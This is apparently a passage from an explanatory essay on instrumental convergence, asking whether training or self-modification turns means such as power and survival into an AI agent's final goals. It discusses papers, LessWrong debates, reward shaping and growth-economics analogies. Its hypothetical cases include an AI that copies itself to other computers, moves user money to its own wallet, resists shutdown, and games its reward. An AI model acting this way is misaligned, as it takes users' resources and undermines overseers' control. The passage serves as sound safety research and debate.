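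A LessWrong commenter suggested another way that power could become a final goal. An agent in a close coalition gives more and more weight to what the other members want, and it might end up rewriting its own goal as power, since power is useful to all of them. The members do have reason to gather power together, but they also want it used for their goals eventually, and an agent that valued power for its own sake would sometimes refuse to use it. They would do better with an ally that shared their goals and gathered power to achieve them.

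### Goal preservation

The agent in the malaria case rejected two rewrites because they would have led to fewer patients. The same reasoning applies to almost any change in a final goal, which is why goal preservation is one of the drives in the earlier table. This drive works against the others becoming final goals. Bostrom notes that the argument covers only final goals. An intelligent agent will constantly revise its subgoals as it learns, because an outdated subgoal serves the final goal badly. He considers goal preservation more fundamental than survival in one respect, because a program that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve a particular body as long as some copy goes on pursuing the goal.

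*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* argues that an agent that can alter its utility function will never choose to do so if it meets two important conditions: it cares only about maximizing that function, and it is intelligent enough to predict what the alteration would do.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). At each step, their agent chooses an action and the utility function it will use at the next step, which can be the one it already has. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the consequences of its modifications and judges the future by its current utility function.

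A chess program can illustrate the danger of an agent changing its own goals. The program plays through a text interface and scores between 0 and 1 at each step, depending on its moves and results. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the program expects to average 0.5 per step by playing, with a discount factor of 0.9. Continuing to play is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5, and a constant score of 1 is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. If the program judges the future by whatever utility function it will have at the time, it compares 10 with 5 and types the command. If it uses its present function instead, it predicts that after the change it would stop trying to win, values that future at about 0, and keeps playing.

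The first program has lost its goal without turning any means into a final goal. Every board position now scores the same, so all it has left to do is prevent anyone from restoring the old function. Everitt and colleagues describe the general worry as a very intelligent agent that switches to a trivially achievable goal and then strives only for survival. A drive then becomes, fairly directly, all that shapes the agent's behaviour. An agent that judges the future by its present goal avoids this.

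Hibbard had similarly argued in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent that plans this way will not choose to modify its utility function or discount factor. Everitt and colleagues point out that he proved only that at least one optimal plan leaves the goal unchanged, so others might change it. They prove that for the right kind of agent every optimal plan is "essentially" non-modifying, meaning that the agent may still make harmless rewrites, such as one that speeds up its computations while leaving its behaviour essentially the same.

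An agent may also have no reason to refuse a harmless promotion of an instrumental goal to a final one. Suppose the malaria agent could add the weak liking for money, at 0.03 per dollar, without affecting its fundraising. It would treat the same 760 patients either way, so its present goal gives it no reason to refuse. But if there is any chance that treatment in the villages will cost $40 per patient, the altered agent might keep $40, worth 1.2 to it, instead of treating a patient, worth 1. An agent that takes this chance into account prefers to stay as it is.

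### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Their argument depends on a distinction between means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, and ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines instrumental rationality as means-rationality. Writers on instrumental convergence want to cover agents with any final goal, including pointless ones, so they can appeal only to means-rationality. According to Southan and colleagues, an agent that drops a goal does not violate means-rationality, because it never fails to take a required means to a goal that it has.

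One of their examples is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she decides to abandon this goal, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. She never failed to achieve the goal while she had it, because nobody offered her cake on Monday and she no longer had the goal on Tuesday.

In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, Southan agreed that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and is usually rational. He argued only that an agent isn't irrational if it gives the goal up, and he wasn't predicting that AI systems would do so. He also admitted that the name "timing problem" was left over from an earlier draft, since the revised argument had less to do with timing.

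A critic answered with a case simplified from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish, but she doesn't press it. The critic argued that she makes her mistake when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall then and is skipping a step needed to get one.

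Southan and colleagues had anticipated this as "the delay objection". They accept that people normally violate means-rationality if they make sure now that they will lack the means later. They make an exception where what people will lack is the goal itself, because by the time the wall goes unpainted, Marian no longer has the goal of a blue wall. The critic replied that Marian is irrational because she skips a necessary step while she still has the goal, whether or not she later fails to reach it. Failure alone doesn't make someone irrational, since people often fail through bad luck. This seems the better account of Marian, since there is little reason to accept the exception for goals unless one already accepts the conclusion.

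Another commenter put the disagreement into symbols. Let V₀ be the agent's goal today, Vₜ its goal at a later time t, and sₜ the state of the world at that time. One type of agent maximizes the sum of V₀(sₜ), so it scores every future state by its current goal. Another maximizes the sum of Vₜ(sₜ), so it scores each future state by the goal it will have then. Suppose a paperclip maker can make 10 paperclips today in either of two ways, one of which also changes its goal to baking cakes. If it would otherwise make 10 a day for 100 days, an agent of the first type refuses the change because it would end up with 10 paperclips instead of 1,000. An agent that considers only today's paperclips could choose either way. Several commenters thought the paper's argument applied only to agents this short-sighted.

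Agents of the second type don't support the paper's argument either, because they aren't neutral about their goals. Like the chess program, they would want to switch at once to something very easy. Southan replied that he assumed neither this type of agent nor short-sightedness. He said abandoning a goal doesn't dissatisfy anything, and needn't satisfy anything either. Another commenter concluded that he was describing goals without desires. If an employee tells the boss that finishing a report is a goal but doesn't care whether it gets done, most people would say it isn't much of a goal. Southan said he was working on another paper about this.

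Both sides have a point, because they are discussing different things. An agent that maximizes the sum of V₀(sₜ) keeps its goal by construction, whatever rationality requires. But an agent can have a goal without scoring its entire future by it, and the idea of taking suitable means to one's ends doesn't rule this out. Southan accepts that AI systems may well protect their preferences, since people do and present systems seem to do so a little. He regards this as an argument from what such systems are likely to be like, which covers fewer possible minds than Omohundro and Bostrom intended.

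The paper therefore weakens one defence of the original goal, but it gives no reason to expect the drives to replace that goal. When Ronya stops wanting cake, she doesn't become fond of the money she would have spent on it, but cares less about it, unless she wants to buy something else.

### Cocoa powder and the oven

In a 2025 LessWrong post, John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that instrumental goals differ in kind from final goals. Their example is a baker whose only final goal is to make a chocolate cake. Once the cake is done, the baker doesn't care if the oven melts or the remaining eggs break. But if the baker has no cocoa powder, getting some becomes an instrumental goal, and the oven and eggs must survive the trip to the shop because the cake still needs them. The instrumental goal, unlike the final goal, comes with an unstated condition that pursuing it must not wreck the baker's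 other subgoals.

If this view is right, turning a means into a final goal does more than give it extra weight. An agent that wants cocoa powder to bake a cake has a reason to keep the oven, but if it wanted cocoa powder for its own sake, it might sell the oven to buy more. The same should be true of instrumental drives. An agent that gathers resources to bake a cake has a reason to stop before it uses up the kitchen.

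However, the condition protects only what this particular baker needs. It gives the baker no reason to spare a neighbour's oven, or even the baker's own oven once the cake comes out. An agent can therefore pursue an instrumental goal in a way that protects the rest of its own plan but disregards everyone else's.

The difference in kind also looks smaller when an agent has several final goals. Someone who wants a cake for its own sake, and also wants a house to live in, won't melt the oven to get the cake. One final goal limits the pursuit of another much as subgoals limit each other. The contrast in the example is therefore partly between having several goals and having only one.

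*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that even if staying in existence helps an agent reach one of its goals, it may not serve the agent's final goals taken together. A bodyguard who wants to live to see a daughter graduate may still step in front of a bullet, because the bodyguard also wants to protect the client. An agent's other goals can therefore outweigh its drive to preserve itself.

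### Agents that don't fit the model

The argument that instrumental goals stay subordinate assumes an agent that has consistent preferences, can tell which of its goals are means, foresees how changing its goals would affect its later actions, and judges the result by its current goal. The case is very strong for such agents. The best exceptions, such as adopting a new final goal to win other people's trust, are changes that serve the original goal.

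It is much less clear how many real agents are like this. One LessWrong writer contends that strong coherence is unnatural for intelligent systems operating in the real world. On this view, an agent that maximizes expected utility is possible, but that doesn't mean one will exist. In the debate with Mijic, a commenter who practised Buddhist meditation said that people can "see through" their goals and stop being ruled by them, and expected a self-aware machine to do the same. Another answered that people do change their goals, for example in religious conversions, but that more advanced agents should do so less, because changing a goal is such a setback by the standards of the current one. That is a good reason for an agent that already judges changes by its current goal, but an agent whose preferences are muddled, or that doesn't know its final goals, may have no settled standard for judging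 a change.

People seem to let their values change fairly often. Bostrom suggests that we do this partly because we don't know exactly what our values are. He also mentions people who don't especially like children but decide to have a child, predicting that they will come to value the child for its own sake. Some of them may already want to become someone who values their child that way, or want the experiences of a parent, so the change may serve a goal they already had.

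Designers can also try to remove the incentive to protect a goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) formally defines goals that accept updates from people. A corrigible goal gives an agent no incentive to prevent such an update, but the agent might still try to get its goal changed, as the chess program did. To test for this, the paper caps the value the agent expects after a change at the value it expects if the goal stays the same. If the cap alters which actions are best, the agent had an incentive to seek the change. An agent that meets both conditions wouldn't choose to turn a means into a final goal, but it also wouldn't resist an update that did so by mistake.

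Yudkowsky's 2001 plan also covers generic goal systems, which lack the clean structure described above. One failure he lists for them is "subgoal stomp", in which a subgoal overrides the goal it should serve.

The mathematical results also leave out the most common way an AI system changes, which is through learning. Everitt and colleagues note that standard learning algorithms, which adjust their behaviour with experience, don't count as self-modifying in their model because the learning rule stays the same. Their agent protects its goal by rejecting a rewrite that it can see in advance. A program in training has no chance to refuse a change in this way, and it could come to value an instrumental goal for its own sake without ever making a decision about its goals.

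## The case that training turns means into ends

A program in training changes after each attempt because the learning rule strengthens whatever came before success, and most of what came before was a means to that success.

The agent that needs a key to open a chest worth 10 at first stores a value of 0 for holding the key. One common learning rule moves a stored value part of the way toward what the next step turned out to be worth, here 9 after discounting. If the rule moves it halfway each time, the key's value is 4.5 after the first chest, 6.75 after the second and about 7.9 after the third, approaching 9. Nothing has gone wrong yet, because the stored value only reflects what the key leads to. If a thief starts emptying the chest, the same rule halves the stored value each time the agent finds the chest empty.

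Other training methods adjust a neural network, a large web of numerical weights, so that the actions in a successful attempt become more likely next time. The adjustment covers every step of the attempt without labelling any of them as a means. A network that picks up keys to open chests and one that simply likes keys get the same score as long as every chest is full, so training on that score doesn't favour the first over the second. Which one training produces depends on other things, such as which is easier for a network to represent. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, by Herd, Read and colleagues, lists "motivation drift" among the sources of goal change.

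### Turner's argument for intrinsic power-seeking

In 2024 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner applied this worry to power, which in his examples mostly means money, computing capacity and the ability to keep running. He argued that AI agents may come to want power intrinsically, in addition to wanting it as a means. His argument has six premises:

1. People will set up AI systems to complete tasks reliably and without supervision.
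2. The process of setting them up will reinforce and generalize whatever behaviour completes tasks reliably.
3. Many tasks involve seeking power.
4. The AI will complete these tasks by seeking power.
5. Training will therefore repeatedly reinforce the power-seeking actions it took.
6. There is a decent chance that the circuits which training strengthens will put gaining power for the AI's own sake first, and not only the user's benefit.

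He concludes that there is a decent chance the AI will seek power for itself when it can. Another version of the argument uses "likely" instead of "a decent chance" in both the sixth premise and the conclusion.

The first two premises describe what AI companies are trying to do. The third is instrumental convergence applied to ordinary work, and it explains why Turner worries about power and not about keys. Spare money and computing capacity help with thousands of tasks, so training will strengthen the habit of getting them in thousands of settings. The fourth and fifth premises follow fairly directly. Whether the argument succeeds depends almost entirely on the sixth, which the others don't imply, since they are also true of an AI that seeks power only when a task calls for it.

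Training on a wide range of tasks could also work against the sixth premise. If some of the thousands of tasks penalize an agent for buying capacity it doesn't need, training will weaken a general liking for capacity and favour a network that checks whether capacity is useful. Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends on how often wasteful accumulation lowers the score. A company that rewards finished tasks and ignores their cost gives its AI little reason to check whether it needs more capacity.

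The sixth premise also conflates wanting power as an end with wanting it for oneself. A bookkeeper who can't bear to spend the client's money wants money as an end, but not for personal use. Another who steals from the accounts to pay for a sister's operation takes money for private purposes, but only as a means. The motivational reading requires an agent like the first bookkeeper. An agent like the second might be just as dangerous, but its drives would serve some other final goal.

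In Turner's mild example, an AI reserves a little more computing capacity than it needs "just in case", negotiates so aggressively that it ruins business relationships, and moves a bit of the user's money into its own Bitcoin wallet. He regards all of this except the wallet as closer to a statistical bias, because each decision could be an innocent mistake. In his severe example, the AI copies itself to other computers in case something happens to the original and says this is the best way to serve the user, which Turner compares to motivated reasoning in people. The AI needn't have a long-term plan against anyone, and it might even care about people a great deal.

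He supports the argument with an analogy to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. Training rewards chatbots for answers that people approve of, and flattery gets approval on many different questions, so training strengthens it. The analogy makes it plausible that training can spread a behaviour well beyond the cases where it is appropriate. But it doesn't support the sixth premise, because a chatbot that flatters to get approval would write much the same answers as one that flatters as an end in itself.

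Turner makes two predictions, which he expects to hold for systems built within three years. The first is that it will be easy to steer AI agents toward seeking power, compared with other goals. The second is that they will seek power in situations unlike those they were trained in, but in ways that don't seem to be part of any larger plan for getting power. He says the predictions aren't precise, and that he would take their failure as at least some evidence that he was wrong.

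### Gwern's reply

The pseudonymous writer Gwern answered that he saw no difference between the "intrinsic" drive and the ordinary instrumental one. He thought that both predictions had already come true, and that anyone should expect as much from a flexible agent that handles many kinds of tasks for many kinds of users. Savings and spare capacity are like insurance. They usually turn out to be unnecessary, but an agent that never bothers with them is not good for any purpose. An agent can sensibly hold them without being able to name a use for them.

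Gwern also asked what "intrinsic" could mean at the level of an agent's parts. At some level an agent has to stop deliberating and act. A muscle "intrinsically desires" to contract when it receives the signal, but the movement still serves the person's purpose. Gwern's response was "so what?" if some circuit inside a network simply pursues power and the network as a whole behaves sensibly because of it.

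Turner doesn't usually read LessWrong comments, so another reader sent him part of the discussion and posted a paraphrase of his answer. According to the paraphrase, Gwern had the claim backwards. Turner reportedly said that the agent as a whole has the intrinsic desire, while its circuits only carry out pieces of the computation and have no desires of their own. He also said that the agent doesn't seek power because a broader plan calls for it. Gwern replied that he didn't understand the answer at all. A third reader still thought Turner was describing a biased instrumental drive. Seeking power works so often that an agent might do it too much, like a carpenter who reaches for the hammer too readily.

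Gwern is right that the two predictions don't help decide the matter. If capable agents need to seek power in many tasks, they will be easy to steer toward it whether they want it as a means or an end. Turner makes a related point when he discusses remedies. An AI that gains power to finish the assigned task and one that gains it as an end take the same actions, so rewarding those actions may strengthen either motive. He hopes for feedback based on the network's internal activity instead of its behaviour.

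But the muscle comparison only works if the circuit stays under the control of the rest of the agent. A muscle stops contracting when the person decides to put the cup down. If the circuit goes on pursuing power when power no longer helps with anything the agent is doing, the agent will waste resources or take them from someone else. So the disagreement is about whether power-seeking switches off when it stops being useful, which experiments can investigate.

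Suppose an agent can reserve a spare computer for $10, and the spare will save $200 of work if the first computer fails. If the chance of failure is 10%, the spare is worth $20, so an agent with almost any goal should buy it. Researchers can then reduce the chance of failure to zero, make sure the agent knows this and has no other use for the spare, and gradually lower the price. An agent that wants spare capacity only as a means won't pay anything, but one that values it at $8 for its own sake will decline at $10 and buy at $7. The highest price an agent will pay for a spare it has no use for roughly measures how much it wants spare capacity for its own sake.

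A fixed habit of reserving a spare before every job could produce the same purchase. To tell a habit from a desire, researchers could also remove the usual way of reserving computers and leave a less obvious one. A habit should lapse when the familiar situation changes, while an agent that wants capacity has a reason to look for another route. Turner's second prediction therefore fits poorly with his own thesis, because power-seeking that never forms part of a larger plan looks more like a habit, or the third reader's bias, than a final goal. His severe example, in which the AI arranges to copy itself elsewhere, would be much better evidence.

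### Subgoal stomp and goal drift

Yudkowsky had considered a similar worry in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* and mostly dismissed it. His example of a "subgoal stomp", a subgoal "stomping on a supergoal", is an AI that sets out to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture, and turns the solar system into computers to do it. He saw two obvious ways for this to happen. The AI might not look far enough ahead to notice that its subgoal ruins its final goal. That is a mistake, but the subgoal is still a subgoal. Or its programmers might give it a final goal that they themselves want only as a means. The AI then loses the context that made the goal sensible, such as the need for a living person to read the proof.

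The Alignment Forum's later wiki entry on *subgoal stomp* defines the term more narrowly, as the replacement of a supergoal by a subgoal, and equates it with "goal displacement". This definition is close to the motivational reading and excludes the first of the 2001 cases.

Turner's argument is closer to another failure described in the 2001 text, "habituation". An AI that often pursues a subgoal may accumulate shortcuts that promote it, and these may keep operating where the subgoal no longer makes sense. Yudkowsky noticed that people who raised this problem always seemed to choose survival or power as the subgoal, which he attributed to human fears, so he used a duller example. For eight weeks, a programmer asks an AI for the time, always between 6:22 and 6:53 PM, and then one day asks at 7:13. The AI answers "Six-thirteen PM" because it is used to starting with "six".

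His main reply was that the AI has a reason to avoid such errors, since they interfere with its final goal. It could record the subgoal behind each shortcut and delete the shortcut when that subgoal no longer applied. He also expected small, harmless errors to appear long before catastrophic ones, and errors to become rarer as the AI became more intelligent. He made an exception for habits that affect how the AI modifies its own goals, which he called a genuine route to catastrophe.

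The reply assumes that an AI's goals are in a separate part of the program that learning doesn't affect. Yudkowsky dismissed as "blatantly anthropomorphic" the idea that pulses of positive feedback could strengthen an AI's curiosity until it replaced the final goal. He thought positive feedback shouldn't be able to wipe out whole systems of thought "(as in a neural network)" or alter the final goals. But today's leading AI systems are neural networks that learn from feedback, and nobody has given them a protected compartment for goals or a record of where each shortcut came from. His exception therefore covers much more than he intended, because the adjustments that build a network's skills can also change its goals.

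In a footnote he considered an AI with a goal it can complete once and for all. After finishing, it should find every action equally pointless. But if it hasn't cleared out all its old subgoals, it might fixate on one of them and pursue it. Such an agent would fail the devaluation test without ever having decided to value the subgoal.

Ben Goertzel, another early writer on artificial general intelligence, used "goal drift" to mean an AI's failure to keep its goals through repeated self-modification. The term includes changes that have nothing to do with the drives. Goertzel (2008) proposed treating each modification as a mapping from one set of goals to the next, and asking which real-world objectives are likely to survive many rounds. His own AI design, Novamente, had no built-in ranking of goals. According to *Novamente goal system*, someone who wanted friendliness to people at the top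 would have to "constantly pump activation" into that goal and encourage the system to represent its other goals as subgoals. In such a design, a means stays subordinate to an end only while something maintains that ranking.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives a reason why a subgoal might lose its connection to the main goal even in a better design. Splitting up a task may be the only efficient way to solve it, and ideally the part of the system that handles a subgoal would still "point back" to the main goal. But that part has to be smaller than the whole system. If the system is building a house, the part that handles the roof can't contain a second complete house-builder, so it has to work from a simplified target. This supports Gwern's point that deliberation has to stop somewhere, and explains how a part could keep pursuing its simplified target even when that doesn't serve the main goal.

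### Treating value as reward

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy, is about a mistake in the reward function, a kind of mistake that Turner's argument doesn't require. The agent learns from an imperfect copy of a person's true reward function, and the paper measures the agent's performance by its average true reward per step over the long run.

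The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability, ε, and takes the agent to the instrumental goal. The reward there is −1 for every step the agent stays, and from there it can move to the final goal. The final goal gives a large reward, M, and sends the agent back to the common state.

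Suppose ε is 1/100 and M is 1,000. A full round then takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 1,000 − 1 = 999. That is about 9.8 per step, and no other plan does better. The worst plan is to reach the instrumental goal and stay there forever, which earns −1 per step.

The instrumental goal has a low reward but a very high value, because the prize is only one step away. In this setting, a state's value measures how much more total reward the agent can expect from there than from the common state, after subtracting the long-run average for each step. Now suppose that the agent's score mixes 98% of the reward with 2% of the value:

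| State | True reward | Value | Score with 2% confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 979.4 | 18.6 |
| Final goal | 1,000 | 990.2 | 999.8 |

By this score, staying at the instrumental goal earns 18.6 per step, while going round as intended earns (18.6 + 999.8) / 102, or about 10. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward falls from 9.8 per step to −1. With these numbers, any confusion above about 1.1% is enough to make the agent stay.

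Under the general theorem, an agent that maximizes the mistaken score gets −1 for any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, provided M is large enough and ε small enough. If β is the share of value in the mixture, the proof works whenever ε is below β/3 and M is above 9/β². For a 10% mixture, that means ε below 1/30 and M above 900. These bounds are stricter than necessary, since the 2% mixture in the table does the same damage without meeting them.

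The paper identifies two conditions that make an environment this fragile. Some states offer a high reward but the agent can't visit them often, while others offer high value and a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them as often as it likes. The first condition matters a lot. If ε were 1, so that the agent never had to wait, a round would take three steps and earn about 333 per step. The same 2% confusion would make staying at the instrumental goal worth less than 6 per step, so the agent would go on to the final goal every time.

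Such a mistake could easily arise when a system learns its reward function from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. A person comparing two clips will probably prefer the one that ends with the agent holding the key, because the person expects the chest to come next. A standard learning method assumes that the choice reflects only the rewards inside the clips, so it assigns reward to the key itself. The researchers prove that the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant if people compare single steps from the same starting point, if the comparisons connect all the states, and if the data are unlimited. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

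Two of the paper's illustrations are hypothetical. In the first, an AI therapist treats patients who compulsively wash their hands, and professional therapists prefer sessions in which the patient delays washing for a minute, a normal early step. The AI may learn to ask for a one-minute delay forever, because a cured patient leaves and provides no more reward. An agent playing the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* did something similar when it climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. In the second, people want an AI to shut down and the learned score rewards steps toward shutting down, so the AI keeps running to take more of them.

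In the shutdown case, the agent seems to treat self-preservation as a means, not as an end as the paper claims. The agent has come to want the preparations for their own sake, and it keeps running only because a machine that is off can't prepare for anything. Its final goal is odd, but survival is still a means to that goal, as Omohundro would have predicted.

Marklund and his co-authors prove the theorem only for the three-state example. They expect the problem to be much more widespread but leave a general theorem to later work. They also think their definition of confusion is probably too strict to fit real systems exactly.

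### Bonuses that cancel out

Designers sometimes reward means on purpose. An agent rewarded only at the end of a long task may never reach the reward, so they add bonuses along the way, which is called reward shaping. This can go wrong in the same way. One agent learning to ride a bicycle got a bonus for moving closer to its destination, and it learned to ride in circles indefinitely.

In the key-and-chest example, the agent is two steps from the prize before it picks up the key, so the value of its state is 8.1. Suppose a designer who knows that the key has a value of 9 adds 9 to the reward for each pickup. Picking up the key and opening the chest is then worth 9 + 8.1 = 17.1. But the agent could also repeatedly pick up and drop the key without opening the chest. It would get 9 every second step, worth 9 / (1 − 0.81), or about 47.4, so it keeps doing this forever.

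Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way of adding bonuses that avoids this. The designer gives every state a number, its potential, written Φ. The bonus for moving from one state to another is the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one. The course notes *Inverse RL* write it as

F = γ × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

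Suppose holding the key has a potential of 9, every other state has a potential of 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Picking up the key then earns 0.9 × 9 − 0 = 8.1, and dropping it earns 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9. The drop comes one step later, so the loop adds up to 8.1 + 0.9 × (−9) = 0. Opening the chest also means the agent no longer holds the key, so it earns the same −9. An agent that keeps the key gets 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9 per step, and these discounted penalties eventually cancel the whole 8.1.

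| Scoring rule | Pick up the key and open the chest | Pick up and drop forever | Pick up and keep forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 for every pickup | 17.1 | 47.4 | 9 |
| Potential-based bonus | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |

The cancellation doesn't depend on the numbers. Along any path, each state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it moves on a step later, and discounting makes the two amounts equal. Only the starting state's potential remains, and it is the same for every plan, so the bonuses can't change which plan is best.

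Ng and his co-authors proved that, in any environment, adding a potential-based bonus to the reward doesn't change which plan is best. They also proved that any other change, apart from rescaling the reward by a positive factor, may make a worse plan look best unless the designer can assume more about the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthened this second result by showing that potential-based bonuses are still the only safe addition even with certain kinds of knowledge about how the environment behaves.

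This gives a fairly sharp distinction between harmless and harmful ways of making a means rewarding. A potential-based bonus rewards the agent for getting the means and takes the reward back when the agent gives it up or keeps it without using it. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that a learner with such bonuses makes the same updates as one without them that starts with higher estimates of what its actions are worth. The bonus therefore acts like advice that the key is useful, which experience can correct, and the agent hasn't acquired a new goal. If a thief empties the chest, an agent with the potential-based bonus expects 0 from fetching the key, so even a tiny penalty will deter it, while the agent that gets 9 for every pickup will keep fetching the key.

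Marklund's mistaken score adds value in the harmful way. If the designers of the three-state example used the values in the table as potentials, reaching the instrumental goal would earn a bonus of 979.4. Because that setting has no discounting, staying there would earn a bonus of 979.4 − 979.4 = 0, and the agent would still incur the usual penalty of 1. The agent would move on, even though the bonus uses the same information about how useful the instrumental goal is as the mistaken score does.

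A bonus that can do harm doesn't always do so. In the key example, opening the chest remains the best plan if the bonus is below about 1.9 per pickup, and if the agent can't drop the key, even a bonus of 9 doesn't change the best plan. The danger is greatest where the agent can collect the bonus repeatedly and the real goal is rewarded only rarely. Several of the drives fit that description fairly well. An agent can keep acquiring money or computing capacity indefinitely, and it can be rewarded for surviving each day, while an ambitious final goal may be rewarded only once in its lifetime.

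But bonuses that only approximate a harmless form may also be unsafe. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* cites experiments by Knox and colleagues (2024) with another kind of learned reward that in theory preserves the best plans. Agents did poorly when the learned reward was only approximately right.

This mathematics covers rewards that someone adds from outside, while Turner is concerned with a liking that develops inside a network whose score may be correct. The theorem still bears on his case if the network acts as though it were adding a bonus to its own score. Training on a correct score would weaken a liking for keys that led the network to pick them up and drop them endlessly. But if no agent could drop a key during training, a liking worth 9 per pickup would not lower the score, and nothing in training would push against it. The endless loop could then appear when the network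 is used somewhere that lets it drop keys.

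## Whether the final goal matters while an agent is still accumulating

An agent that will be accumulating for a long time may give no sign of its final goal. This is the best evidence for the behavioural reading, which holds that the final goal makes no difference to what an agent does. How strongly it supports that reading depends mostly on when the agent wants its results, as a small model shows.

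The agent starts with one unit of capital, for example a workshop that can build more workshops. The model has 20 steps. At each step, the agent can turn any amount of its capital into its product, say stamps, at one stamp per unit. The capital it keeps doubles by the next step, so an agent that keeps all of it has 2 units at step 2, 4 at step 3 and 524,288 at step 20.

### Four ways of wanting stamps

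One agent wants to make as many stamps as possible and doesn't care when it makes them. A unit of capital converted at step 1 gives it one stamp, but the same unit would grow to 524,288 units if invested until step 20. The agent therefore invests everything for 19 steps and converts all its capital into stamps at step 20.

A second agent wants stamps at every step. Its utility at each step is the logarithm of the number of stamps it makes then, so going from 1 stamp to 2 adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 2,000, and it will give up almost anything to avoid a step with no stamps. It has to divide its starting unit of capital among the 20 steps. The share it reserves for step 5 doubles four times before then, but with logarithmic utility those doublings add the same amount to the total whether the share is large or small. Growth therefore doesn't affect the best division, which is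 20 equal shares. The agent uses up a twentieth of its capital at step 1, a nineteenth of what it has at step 2, and so on until it uses up the rest at step 20.

A third, impatient agent values a stamp at only 40% of one received a step earlier. Waiting one step would get it two stamps instead of one, but those two are worth only 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 stamps to it now, so it converts its only unit immediately. Any agent that discounts by more than half per step does the same. An agent that discounts by 49% values two stamps a step later at 1.02 stamps now, so it invests until step 20 like the first agent.

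The fourth agent counts total stamps, as the first does, but its model has no last step. Waiting one more step always doubles the number of stamps it could make, so it keeps waiting and never makes any.

| Agent | Capital at step 10 | Total stamps |
|---|---|---|
| Counts total stamps, 20 steps | 512 | 524,288 |
| Logarithmic utility at each step | 282 | 52,429 |
| Discounts by 60% per step | 0 | 1 |
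| Counts total stamps, no last step | 512 | 0 |

If the first agent wanted paperclips instead of stamps, and a unit of capital made either equally well, it would behave the same way for the first 19 of its 20 steps. The behavioural reading is true of that swap during those steps. But the four agents in the table all want stamps, and three of them behave differently from one another in step 1. An agent's final goal includes both what it wants to make and how it counts results over time, and how it counts results affects its behaviour from the start.

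The amount of capital a final goal requires also matters. Bostrom's agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips would have enough capital for them at step 6, and after that it would have no use for more, except perhaps to check the count.

### The turnpike

In 1958, the economists Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow found a more general version of the first agent's behaviour when they asked how an economy should build up its capital if all that matters is the stock it has at the end. Their model has many kinds of capital, and one mix of them makes the whole stock grow fastest. If the plan is long enough, the best path moves to that mix early, stays near it for most of the time, and leaves it only toward the end for the mix the planner wants.

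Trélat and Zuazua (2025), in *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, quote a passage that compares long-run economic growth to driving between two towns. If the towns are far apart, it is worth joining the turnpike even if this adds a few miles at either end, but if they are close together, the best route may never touch it. In the passage, the fast-growing mix of capital is "temporarily optimal" even if nobody wants it as a final result, which is a fairly exact description of an instrumental goal.

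Radner (1973), in *Paths of Economic Growth that are Optimal*, proved that the best path can be away from the fast-growing mix for only a limited number of periods, and that this limit doesn't depend on the length of the plan. If the limit is six periods, the planner's goal could affect the mix for 30% of a 20-period plan, but only 3% of a 200-period plan.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The planner cares only about the final stock. The agent with logarithmic utility violates this condition.
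- The planner's preferences don't depend on scale, so doubling every item in the final stock never changes which of two stocks is better. The agent that wants 32 paperclips violates this one.
- Doubling all the inputs doubles the output, and the economy has no fixed supply of land or fuel that eventually runs short.
- Only one mix grows fastest. If two mixes grew equally well, two planners could stay on different ones throughout.

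The survey by Trélat and Zuazua proves a related theorem for a planner who does care about the journey. The planner steers a system from a fixed starting point to a fixed end point, and at every moment pays a penalty that increases with the distance from some preferred condition. The theorem covers systems that change in proportion to their state and the controls, with penalties that grow as the square of the distance, provided that the controls can move the system from any state to any other. The best path then stays close to one steady state, except near the beginning and the end. At time t in a plan of length T, its distance from that state is at most some constant times

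e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T−t))

where ν is a positive number that depends on the system. With ν = 0.5 and a plan of 100 hours, the limit falls to about 8% of its initial size after 5 hours, stays practically at zero through the middle, and is back at 8% five hours before the end.

For example, a building manager takes over at 10 degrees, must hand the building back at 15 degrees, and would like it to be 20 degrees in between. If the plan is long enough, the starting and final temperatures have almost no effect on the middle, when the temperature settles at the best compromise between 20 degrees and the heating bill. A manager who preferred 25 degrees would settle on a warmer temperature. Under the theorem, the required end state is irrelevant for most of the plan, but the planner's preferences about the states along the way determine which steady state the system settles in.

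Patience has a similar effect in growth models where the planner values consumption along the way. In these models, the planner does best by building up capital until the return on one more unit equals the discount rate plus the rate of population growth. If the population grows by 1% a year, a planner who discounts by 2% stops adding capital per person when the return falls to 3%, while one who discounts by 5% stops at 6% and so ends up with less capital per person.

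### Investors with distant horizons

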